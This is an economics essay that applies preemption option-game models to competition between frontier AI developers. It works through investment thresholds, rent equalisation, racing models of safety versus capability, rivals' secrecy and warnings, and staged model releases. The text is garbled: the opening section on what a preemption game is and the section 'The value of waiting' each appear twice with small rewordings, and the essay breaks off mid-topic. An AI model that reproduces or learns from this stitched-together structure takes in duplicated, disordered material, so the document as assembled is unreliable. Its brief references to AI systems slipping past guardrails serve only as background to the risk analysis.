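# Do preemption option-game models fit competition between frontier AI developers?

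## What is a preemption option game, and what does it assume?

A preemption option game is an economic model in which rivals hold the same irreversible investment opportunity, and each may invest early to avoid being second. It combines real options theory with the theory of timing games. Real options theory treats a firm's freedom to invest later as an asset with a price, much like a call option on a share. The theory of timing games studies contests in which players choose only when to move. In the combined model, each firm weighs the benefit of waiting against the risk that a rival will invest first.

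Economists have developed the model since the mid-1980s, mostly to study new technology, patents and real estate. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it also describes companies competing to build the most capable AI systems, once the model allows for a disaster that strikes every competitor.

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. They buy or rent very large amounts of computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, and use it to train a model by adjusting the numbers in a huge network until it does well on its training data and tasks. They then test the model and release it to customers. Some people, including people who run these companies, fear that this work could end in catastrophe. Tan cites a 2023 statement from the Centre for AI Safety, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google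 DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The underlying worry is about control, because developers may fail to make a very capable system's aims match what people want, and such a system might get past guardrails that engineers designed for weaker ones.

If that worry has any merit, release timing matters a good deal, and so does whatever leads a company to release earlier.

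### The value of waiting

The model starts with a firm that has no rival. The firm can invest a sum C once, which it cannot recover, and from then on it earns x a year. This income varies with demand. It follows a random walk in proportional terms (a "geometric Brownian motion"), so a fall from 8 to 4 is as large a step as a rise from 8 to 16. Its average growth rate is μ and its volatility is σ.

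The usual way to judge such a project is to compare its cost, C, with the present value of its income. At a discount rate r, an income that now stands at x is worth x/(r − μ), and the net-present-value rule is to invest as soon as this exceeds C. That rule would be right if the firm had to invest now or never, but the firm can also wait. Waiting means losing the income it could have had in the meantime, but the firm can still invest if demand rises and keeps its money if demand collapses. The option value of waiting is what a decision-maker gains by keeping an irreversible choice open while learning more.

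To put a number on it, ask what it is worth today to receive one dollar at the moment when x first climbs to some higher level b. The dollar may come late, or never. An asset that pays nothing in the meantime has to grow at the discount rate on average, or nobody would hold it, and for a claim of this kind that requirement gives a value of (x/b)ᵝ, where β is the root greater than one of

½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0.

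A plan to invest when x reaches b is therefore worth (x/b)ᵝ × (b/(r − μ) − C). A higher b makes the eventual profit larger and puts it further off. The best compromise, which I will label m for a firm that is alone in the market, would be

m = β/(β − 1) × (r − μ)C.

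## What is a preemption option game, and what does it assume?

A preemption option game is an economic model in which rivals hold the same irreversible investment opportunity, and each may invest early to avoid being second. It combines real options theory with the theory of timing games. The first treats a firm's freedom to invest later as an asset with a price, similar to a call option on a share. The second studies contests in which players choose only when to move. The combined model describes a firm that wants to wait but fears that a rival will invest first.

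Economists developed the model from the mid-1980s, mostly to study new technology, patents and real estate. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it also describes companies competing to build the most capable AI systems, once it allows for a disaster that strikes every competitor.

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. They buy or rent computing power on a very large scale, mostly specialised chips in data centres. They use it to train a model by adjusting the numbers in a huge network until the network does well on the data and tasks it is given. They then test the model and release it to customers. Some people, including people who run these companies, fear that this work could end in catastrophe. Tan cites a 2023 statement from the Centre for AI Safety, signed by the heads of OpenAI,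 Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The underlying worry is that developers could lose control of a very capable system. They may fail to make its aims match what people want, and it might get past guardrails that engineers designed for weaker systems.

If that worry has any merit, release dates matter a good deal, and so does whatever makes a company release earlier.

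### The value of waiting

We start with a firm that has no rival. It can spend a sum C once, which it cannot recover, and from then on it earns an income of x a year. This income varies with demand. We assume x follows a geometric Brownian motion, which is a random walk in proportional terms, with an average growth rate μ and a volatility σ. Halving from 8 to 4 is therefore as large a step as doubling from 8 to 16.

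Under the usual net-present-value rule, the firm invests in such a project as soon as the present value of the income exceeds the cost C. With a discount rate r, an income that now stands at x has a present value of x/(r − μ). The rule would be right if the firm had to invest now or never, but the firm can also wait to see how demand changes. If demand collapses, the firm still has its money, and if demand rises, it can invest then, having lost only the income it could have earned while waiting. The option value of waiting is what a decision-maker gains by keeping an irreversible choice open while learning more.

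To put a number on it, ask what it is worth today to receive one dollar at the moment when x first climbs to some higher level b. The dollar may come late, or never. An asset that pays nothing in the meantime has to grow at the discount rate on average, or nobody would hold it, and for a claim of this kind that requirement gives a value of (x/b)ᵝ, where β is the root greater than one of

½σ²β(β − 1) + μβ − r = 0.

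A plan to invest when x reaches b is therefore worth (x/b)ᵝ × (b/(r − μ) − C). A higher b makes the eventual profit larger and puts it further off. For a firm alone in the market the best compromise is the threshold

m = β/(β − 1) × (r − μ)C.

The factor (r − μ)C is the break-even income, at which a firm following the net-present-value rule would invest. The factor β/(β − 1) is always greater than one and grows with volatility.

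The rest of this section uses a discount rate of 4%, zero drift, volatility of 20% a year and a cost of 100. The equation for β becomes 0.02 × β(β − 1) = 0.04, so β = 2. An income of x a year for ever is worth 25x, so the project breaks even at x = 4. Since β/(β − 1) = 2, the firm waits until x reaches twice that level, or 8.

Suppose x = 6. Investing at once yields 150 − 100 = 50, while waiting until x reaches 8 is worth (6/8)² × 100 = 56.25. The firm does better to wait, even though the project already promises a profit of half its cost, because demand may fall, in which case the firm avoids spending the 100.

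### Two firms, one opportunity

An oil company with a lease can wait to drill because nobody else may drill there. Most investment opportunities come with no such right. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000), the working paper version of a 2002 article, starts from the point that a firm's option to wait is worth less if a competitor can use up the opportunity first.

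The reasoning about rivals is older than the reasoning about uncertainty. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms that could each adopt a new technology, in a model with no randomness. Waiting was attractive because the cost of adoption fell with time, as Steg (2016) explains in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that adopted early paid more, but it delayed its rival, which would have to share the market and so would wait for the cost to fall further. Huisman and Kort (1999) added uncertainty to that game in *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting*. Weeds did the same for research, with firms competing for a patent whose value fluctuates and making discoveries at random times. Steven Grenadier had already applied similar ideas to property developers. The settings of these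 models differ more than their mathematics, and Steg shows that one general framework can cover most of them.

In about the simplest version that still shows the mechanism, two identical firms can each invest C. Huisman, Kort and colleagues (2004), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, call this the new market model because neither firm earns anything before it invests. A sole investor earns x. Once both have invested, each earns kx, where k is between zero and one. The firm that invests first is the leader and the other is the follower, and neither role is assigned in advance.

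One solves such a game backwards, starting with the follower. By the time it decides, the leader has already moved and there is nobody left to fear. The follower's problem is thus the lone firm's problem over again, with an income of kx instead of x, and its threshold is

f = β/(β − 1) × (r − μ)C/k.

With k = 0.5 this comes to 16, twice the lone firm's threshold. When x gets there the follower earns 8 a year, worth 200, for an outlay of 100. Seen from any lower x, then, the value of being the follower is

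F(x) = (x/f)ᵝ × (kf/(r − μ) − C), or in the example (x/16)² × 100.

Neither f nor F depends on when the leader moved. The follower cares only that it is second.

The leader, once it has paid, has no decisions left to make. It collects x until demand reaches the follower's threshold and kx after that. Its value is the value of an undisturbed monopoly, less the cost, less what it expects to lose when the follower turns up:

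L(x) = x/(r − μ) − C − (x/f)ᵝ × (1 − k)f/(r − μ), or in the example 25x − 100 − (x/16)² × 200.

(The 200 is half an income of 16, capitalised at 25.) The preemption threshold, p, is the lowest x at which leading is worth as much as following. Setting L equal to F in the example gives

25x − 100 = 300 × (x/16)².

With y = x/16, the equation becomes 3y² − 4y + 1 = 0, which factors into (3y − 1)(y − 1) = 0. So x is either 16/3 (about 5.33) or 16. The lower root is the preemption threshold, and the upper root is the follower's own threshold, above which both firms would want to be in the market anyway. With less convenient numbers the equation has no simple solution, but *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption* (Mason and Weeds, 2009) proves for a more general version that exactly one root lies below the lone firm's threshold.

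The table gives the value of each course at several levels of demand.

| Demand x | No rival, invest now | No rival, best plan | Lead now | Follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 25 | −12.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 25 | 39.1 | 5.5 | 9.8 |
| 5.33 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 6 | 50 | 56.3 | 21.9 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 12 | 200 | 200 | 87.5 | 56.3 |
| 16 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 100 |

At x = 4, where a lone firm would break even, a leader expects to lose 12.5 because it will later face a competitor. Fear of being second therefore drives these two firms from 8 down to 5.33, only two thirds of the way to that break-even point.

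### Why a later date does not hold

Suppose that one firm plans to invest at 8, as it would if it were alone, and its rival anticipates this. If the rival waits, it becomes the follower and holds something worth 25. If it invests a moment earlier, at 7.9, it becomes the leader and holds something worth almost 49, so it plans to invest at 7.9. The first firm anticipates this too, and would rather invest at 7.8 than be beaten at 7.9. The same reasoning applies at every level where leading is worth more than following, so the planned investment level keeps falling until it reaches 5.33. At that level leading and following are worth the same, and below it a firm would rather follow.

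One firm therefore invests at 5.33 and the other waits for 16. When the first firm invests, both positions are worth 11.1, so neither firm would gain by switching places. Fudenberg and Tirole called this rent equalisation. Competition to be first continues until leading is worth no more than following. The leader earns more for a while as the sole supplier, but the loss from investing too soon offsets that gain.

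If the law named one firm as leader and barred the other from investing first, the leader would wait until x reached 8, as a lone firm would. At x = 5.33, its position would be worth 22.2, compared with 11.1 under preemption. The follower gets 11.1 in both cases, because its value does not depend on when the leader invests. Preemption therefore reduces the firms' combined value by a third, from 33.3 to 22.2, with no gain to either firm.

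There is another way to see the loss. With no drift, the chance that x ever climbs from one level to a higher one is the ratio of the two. From 5.33, demand reaches 8 in two cases out of three. In the remaining case a patient firm would never have invested at all, while the hurried leader has already spent its 100. Demand reaches 16, and brings in the follower, in only one case out of three. (So the leader keeps its monopoly for good mainly when the market disappoints.)

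The argument about moving a moment earlier has a technical problem. Continuous time has no "next moment", so two firms that both want to invest as soon as x passes some level would seem to invest together. Fudenberg and Tirole devised a richer description of strategies to deal with this, and Riedel and Steg, in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (2014), extended it to uncertain demand, with market entry by two firms as their example. When x rises to 5.33 from below, each firm has an even chance of being the leader, and they do not invest at the same time.

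It is less harmless if the opportunity opens when x is already high, say at 8, because a regulation has changed overnight. Both firms then want to lead. In Huisman and colleagues' analysis, if the firms cannot coordinate, each invests with a probability that leaves the other indifferent, and if neither invests they try again at once. That probability is (L − F)/(L − J), where J is the value to each firm if both invest together. In the example J is 12.5 × 8 − 100 = 0, so the probability is (50 − 25)/(50 − 0), or one half. Repeating this until at least one firm invests gives three equally likely outcomes: one firm leads, the other leads, or both invest, each paying 100 for something worth 100. On average each firm ends up with 25, the same as the value of following. In Huisman and colleagues' own example, which uses different numbers, the chance that both invest at once is 28%.

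Rent equalisation depends on the two firms being alike. Huisman and colleagues find that if one firm can invest more cheaply, the leader and follower no longer earn the same, and if the cost gap is wide enough, the weaker firm does not want to lead at all. The stronger firm then invests at the date it would have chosen without the threat of preemption. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that equal rents also do not carry over to competition among more than two firms, and Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, found that with more players investment dates can bunch together. Because there are more than two frontier developers, the equality of 11.1 and 11.1 is the least reliable part of the theory for this case.

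Some versions of the game also have equilibria in which both firms wait. In Weeds's research race, a firm that starts prompts its rival to start sooner, so both may prefer to delay. In Steg's framework, joint waiting requires that the first investment reduce revenue the other firm already earns, so it cannot occur in the example here, where firms have no revenue before they invest.

More uncertainty makes a lone firm wait longer, without limit. In the example, it also makes rivals wait somewhat longer. Raising volatility from 20% to 40% raises the lone firm's threshold from 8 to 14.9 and the preemption threshold from 5.33 to 9.1. But the example favors waiting, because the leader loses its whole advantage once the follower enters. Mason and Weeds also consider a leader that stays ahead afterwards. If it kept three quarters of x while the follower got half, the first investment would never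 come later than x = 16, however volatile the market became. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, studies competing firms in another kind of market and likewise reports that competition has a dramatic effect on when they exercise their options. Huisman and Kort found cases in which a firm's best choice is to invest even though the net present value is negative. That cannot happen in the new market model, because a firm there can always stay out and lose nothing.

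### What the derivation takes for granted

The step from 8 to 5.33 rests on several assumptions, and each does a definite job in the algebra.

Each firm can see the other's moves. In Weeds's model all actions are common knowledge, and the other versions work the same way. A follower that knows it is second can wait for 16, and the leader earns x undivided only as long as the sight of its investment keeps the follower out. Preemption depends on this response. Steg points out that the effect disappears when firms fix their investment dates at the outset and do not react to one another, as in an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum. A firm that cannot tell whether its rival has already invested does not know whether it can choose between L and F or has only F.

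Each firm can invest only once. It pays the full 100 at once, cannot recover it, and can do nothing afterwards to influence the outcome. Waiting has value because the investment is irreversible. A firm that could recover its money would invest at 4 and pull out if demand fell. Irreversibility also makes the leader's position credible, because the follower knows it cannot frighten the leader out. The race has a definite winner because each firm invests in a single move, so leadership passes at a single instant. If firms could invest a little at a time, it would be less clear what investing "just before the rival" meant. The restriction to one investment can even reverse the result. Huisman and colleagues consider firms that may invest only once, in a technology that a better one will replace at a random date. If the better one is likely to come soon, but not so soon that both firms wait for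 it, the follower does better than the leader, so each firm would rather the other went first.

The model also assumes an advantage to investing first. At x = 8, leading is worth 50 and following is worth 25, and this gap is the sole cause of the race. The parameter k controls the gap. When k = 1, there is no reason to hurry, and the first investment again happens at x = 8. As k falls towards zero, the winner-take-all case, the first investment happens earlier, approaching the break-even point of x = 4. Weeds observes that in this extreme case the ordinary net-present-value rule is correct again, so real options theory is not needed.

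The firm that hurries bears the losses from haste. A leader that invests at 5.33 takes a worse gamble than one that waits for 8, and it risks its own 100. F includes no loss to the follower if the leader's project fails. Tan stresses that in the earlier models a failed investment costs at most what the investor put in. Haste in the standard model therefore mainly hurts shareholders, and it can even benefit the public. Huisman and colleagues find that when the investment is cheap, consumers can gain more from getting a new product early than the firms lose by rushing it. A shared catastrophe would also lower the follower's value and give outsiders a reason to care when the leader invests.

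The model also assumes that information arrives while a firm waits. This assumption gets less notice, perhaps because it is built into the random walk. If volatility in the example is zero, the lone firm invests at 4, because it has nothing to learn by waiting. With volatility, both firms receive news about x at the same time, and at the same rate whether or not anybody has invested. This describes a company watching the demand for office space fairly well, but it fits poorly where people learn by doing. In another model that Huisman and colleagues review, the leader's entry reveals to the follower whether the market is good or bad. If that information is worth more than the advantage of being first, each firm tries to outwait the other. Mason and Weeds mention an opposite case, from Dixit and Pindyck's textbook on investment, in which a firm finds out what a project costs only by starting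 it, so uncertainty can speed investment up. Both cases seem possible for frontier developers. If the faults of an AI system come to light mainly when somebody trains it or releases it to customers, then a year in which every developer holds back may teach them much less than the model assumes.

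## Can AI developers see what their rivals are doing?

In the entry game of the previous section, a firm only needs to know whether its rival has invested yet. A frontier developer that wants to know where a rival stands also needs to know how much computing power the rival is buying, what it is training, how good its unreleased models are, and how much work it puts into safety. In 2026, outsiders could see spending on computing power fairly well, but they could see much less of the rest.

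### What outsiders could see in 2026

Spending is hard to hide. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are listed companies and tell their shareholders how much they plan to invest. After the first quarter, their plans for 2026 totalled about $725 billion, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The buildings are visible too, since a large data centre needs land and a lot of electricity. The research group Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), at about 946 megawatts. Rivals learn less from these public figures about a developer that rents its computing power, because a cloud provider's total does not show how much each customer uses.

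Rivals can see less of the training runs inside those buildings than of the buildings themselves. A site's power capacity limits how much computing it can do, but the same load could come from one very large run, a dozen small experiments, or answering customers' questions. Rivals mostly learn about a particular run when the developer chooses to mention it. For example, OpenAI disclosed in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until August 28. Other companies could hardly have checked this themselves.

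The capability of an unreleased model is even harder to judge. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Rivals could study only the manuscripts, which OpenAI had selected. They could infer roughly the minimum the model can do in mathematics, but very little about its weaknesses or its ability in other fields. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, treat this gap between internal and public capability as a general feature of the industry. They cite a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the risks from AI agents that companies run internally.

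Even a released model's capability is hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in June it said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. So outside measurements may wrongly show one developer as behind another, or the two as level.

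The main public evidence of a developer's safety work is the system card, a document in which the developer describes a model's tests and risks at release. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) reports that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A competitor can read these conclusions but has to take the developer's word for them, and cannot see which tests the developer skipped or how long it delayed the release for testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. These evaluators would see much more than the public does, but how much rivals learned would depend on what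 the evaluators were allowed to pass on.

### How a firm reads a rival's silence

Firms outside AI also spend visibly while keeping their results secret. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, note that a firm's research budget, laboratories and staff are usually public even when its findings are not, and they base their model of a patent race on this difference.

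In one model, two firms do research at a running cost. Improvements arrive at random moments, and each adds a random amount to the value of the invention the firm could patent. Either firm can end the race at any time by patenting what it has, and the firm that patents first gets more than the other. Until then, each firm sees its own improvements but knows only that the other has not patented yet.

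A rival's silence is still informative, and it becomes more alarming the longer it lasts. In a simplified version of the model, a rival makes one breakthrough a year on average and releases a product as soon as it has two. After t years of silence, the chance that it already has one breakthrough is t/(1 + t), which is one in three after six months, one in two after a year and three in four after three years. The risk that it will release within the next month rises accordingly, from almost nothing at the start towards about 8%.

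In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, each firm patents once the value of its invention passes a threshold, which the firm lowers over time in response to this growing risk. The threshold is high at the start because the rival has only just begun and has nothing to patent. Late in the race, the firm believes that its rival's invention is just below the rival's threshold and that any further improvement will lead the rival to patent. The firm therefore patents an invention that it would earlier have kept improving.

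Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the race is shorter on average when each firm can see the other's improvements, even though a firm whose rival has achieved nothing has less reason to hurry. If a firm knows that its rival is about to patent, its best reply is to patent at once, which sets off the same undercutting that lowered the first investment from 8 to 5.33 in the previous section. Under private information this happens slowly, because neither firm can tell whether the other is close. With public information the firms immediately drop to the low threshold that they would otherwise approach only in the long run. The race with public progress has several possible equilibria, and it is shorter even in the one where the firms wait longest.

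*Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) presents a related model in which competitors enter the game at random, secret times, so a firm learns that it has a rival only when the rival moves. Here too, private information tends to reduce the profit that firms lose by moving too early. The model suits a developer that does not know whether an unannounced laboratory is close behind.

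Hopenhayn and Squintani extend their result from patents to market entry, finding that firms enter later when their preparations are secret. For frontier developers, this would mean later releases than the standard model predicts, though still earlier than the firms would choose together, at least where each firm's payoff depends only on its own progress. But this application relies heavily on the model's assumption that both firms know exactly how a research budget translates into the frequency and size of improvements. A developer that learns its rival has a 946-megawatt site knows something about the rival's pace, but a better training method can get more out of the same chips, and outsiders can't see the method. The developer could therefore overestimate its rival and hurry for no reason, a mistake the model doesn't account for.

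### Knowing how far ahead the rival is

Researchers who study risky technology races approach secrecy differently. They take the race as given and ask how much safety each side gives up to win. Their starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's success. When μ is large, capability matters a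 lot compared with what a team can gain by reducing safety.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can catch up only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, which is then its probability of success. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s to it, where e is the enmity between the teams. Catching up and staying behind are worth the same when s = Δ/e, so this is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to catch up. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster.

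A team that knows only its own capability can't react to the gap between itself and its rivals. It takes large risks if it is weak and small ones if it is strong. If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same level of safety. The table applies the formulas in the report to two teams.

| Enmity e | Range of capability μ | No information | Each knows its own capability | Both know both capabilities |
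|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues write in their summary that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other, but their formulas support this only in part. Complete ignorance is always safest. However, at an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, learning each other's capabilities lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%. Private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability, is safer than public knowledge when μ is large, because a reckless winner is then rare. With private knowledge, a weak team is reckless but wins only if the other is weaker still. With public knowledge, the winner is reckless whenever the two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong.

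Complete ignorance doesn't really describe AI developers in 2026. It was a fair description in 2013, as Armstrong and colleagues noted, because researchers knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. A company that has trained several generations of models knows more than that about its own abilities.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, question a different part of the set-up. In the earlier model a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. They let luck into the race, so that a state with net performance k (capability minus safety) beats one with k′ with probability

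1/(1 + e^(−m(k − k′))).

Here e is the mathematical constant, and η stands for enmity. The parameter m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0, each developer is equally likely to win, and as m approaches infinity, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Whether secrecy is safer than public knowledge of capabilities depends on m, which sets how strongly a small lead affects the chance of winning. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous when m is above 6, and secrecy is more dangerous when m is below 6. At m = 6, a lead worth a tenth of the whole range of safety gives a 65% chance of winning, compared with 100% in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. As m falls further, two states that know they are close gain less from cutting safety, so they quickly restore it. States that cannot see each other's capabilities adjust much more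 slowly because they do not know that the race is close. Openness also still lets some states find out that they are far apart, and they then compete less hard.

They illustrate both effects with historical examples. The American satellite programme was not urgent until October 1957, when Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States launched a satellite four months later. Secrecy did harm in the race for intercontinental missiles. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them as early as 1959, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about his factories. The Americans built fast, and by 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. These examples were chosen to fit a model, so they do not test it. But in the missile case, the Americans overestimated how much their rival could build, which made its secrecy more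 alarming. Hopenhayn and Squintani rule out this kind of mistake by assumption.

In most of this work, only the winner's safety matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser runs risky tests too. Each side takes the whole performance loss from its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. If both sides' safety counts equally and enmity is close to its maximum, states that know nothing about anyone's capability choose about half as much safety as they do when only the winner's safety matters. This version probably fits AI better, since a developer can test a dangerous model internally and still lose the race.

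### Warnings that a rival cannot check

A developer may also learn of a danger that its rivals don't know about, such as alarming behaviour in its unreleased model. Ideally, it would tell the others and everyone would slow down, but a developer gains when its rivals slow down, whether or not the danger is real.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Because the labs fear losing their place in the race, they set too high a threshold of risk for acting, and even a compelling warning fails to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the tendency of some systems to stay as they are when conditions change. A lab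 that receives a warning may also suspect the sender of inflating it. If a lab shows only its most alarming results to get its rival's attention, it gives the rival a reason to distrust whatever it shares.

On this analysis, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. That is reassuring when two developers are nearly level, but less so when one has a long lead, because its rival may believe the warning only after building something nearly as dangerous. An outside evaluator with access to both companies could shorten that delay if both trust it.

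### Does secrecy speed up the first move or slow it down?

In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, secrecy slows the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, reaches nearly the opposite result. Its two firms can change how fast they develop at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the better of the two deployed models gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits. Both firms may keep to pace g as long as neither sees the other speed up, because each knows the other would respond by going to full speed.

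Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays hidden for a fixed lag L before its developer deploys it. A firm that abandons restraint has that long before its rival notices, and it gains a permanent lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If g is one half and models stay hidden for six months, the lead is worth three months of work at full speed. The firms race at any lag if the danger is slight, and restraint is possible at any lag if the danger is very great. Between those extremes, restraint is possible only if the lag is short enough, which is why Fudenberg and Koh see a use for evaluators inside the companies. Even a short lag does not guarantee restraint, because for every lag they consider there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race.

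The disagreement comes from what a firm can do with the news. In the patent race the first move ends the game. A firm that sees its rival's progress can do nothing with the knowledge except move sooner, so the knowledge only adds to its fear. In the other model the game goes on, and a firm that sees its rival speed up can answer. The expectation of that answer is what keeps the rival from speeding up. The same goes for stopping: Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that slower news of a rival's stop carries the technology further. The decisiveness of a small lead, on which Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues differ, is a separate matter and concerns how much care a developer gives up. (Being observed is also not the same as publishing. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish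 their capability findings at once, because no lab can then get ahead.)

For frontier developers, the observability assumption holds only for releases. Rivals know the same day when a company puts a model on the market, though releasing it in stages makes the date of the move less definite. Rivals also know roughly what each company spends, but not how much progress it has made. The standard model leaves out this hidden progress because its firms make no progress of their own before they invest. If release is the move that counts, hidden progress should delay it, although developers who overestimate each other may hurry anyway.

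But the move that counts may come before release. While no customer could use it, the model behind the 722 manuscripts was doing research that OpenAI thought worth publishing. If a developer can get much of the benefit from a model before anyone outside has seen it, then training that model is already a way of getting ahead, and rivals cannot see it happen. Secrecy then encourages haste, because a developer that holds back cannot be sure that the others are doing the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a hidden AI model earns nothing until deployment, which understates the temptation to rush. It also can do no harm until then, which leaves out a risk that might restrain a developer.

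## Is there one decisive move, or a series of small ones?

In the standard model, each firm pays 100 and enters the market on a single date. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest flagship model, several dates could count. Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, first mentioned Gemini 4 publicly in July 2026, during the main training run. By September 30, thousands of Google employees were using Argon, according to Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled*. Google gave a small group of outside testers access that day and opened the model to paying customers thirteen days later.

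Any of these steps could put Google ahead of its rivals or do some harm. A step resembles the investment in the standard model if Google cannot reverse it and it gives a rival some reason to hold off.

### From buying chips to releasing a model

A developer first needs computing power, which the largest companies buy in instalments. In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest at least $640 billion during the year. By July the planned total was $720 to $745 billion, and in October the upper end fell to $740 billion (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). These revisions look like companies waiting to see how demand develops, but some have other causes. Microsoft, for example, cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

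Once the chips are in place, the developer trains a model and can use it inside the company. On the day the first outsiders got access to Argon, Google said that a team of Argon agents had found ways to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory in its data centres. Google was therefore already benefiting from the model before outsiders could use it.

Those first outsiders got access through Google's Fairwind programme, which offers advanced models to trusted customers, government agencies and security companies (Google, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). Google vets each organisation and forbids it to resell or share its access (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). Schenck wrote in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that wider access would follow once Google was satisfied that the model was robust. Google set no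 date for it. This is close to the textbook case for waiting, though the wait was short. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers were getting the model. People with free accounts still had to wait (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*).

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. According to *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI gave access to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and planned to reach paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 separately, with different safeguards. In both cases, the release date depends on the customer and the safeguards.

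Developers also make smaller moves between flagship releases. Google put out four Flash models in 106 days while its flagship was still unreleased, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

### What a developer can take back

A company that drops a plan to train a model can use the same chips to answer customers' questions (inference). Amazon's chief executive says inference already accounts for well over half of the AI revenue at its cloud business, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*. Buying chips therefore doesn't commit a company to any particular model, though it does commit the company to AI in general, because both uses would be worth less if demand for AI fell.

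The contracts for AI infrastructure are also much harder to change than the yearly budgets. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion over the coming years, according to a Bloomberg report that the Chinese news site IT之家 summarised in *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*. Nearly half of Meta's $800 billion is for data-centre leases that have not yet started, some of them lasting 30 years. The total includes non-AI spending such as Meta's consumer hardware and Amazon's content licences, and the companies count their commitments differently. Even so, a company that can trim this year's plan by 3% may be unable to change much of what it must pay in 2035.

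A training run is easier to stop. The developer loses the electricity and chip time it has used, but it can save the half-trained model and return to it. It can also finish a model and keep it from the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the staff still remember what worked and can use it in the next run.

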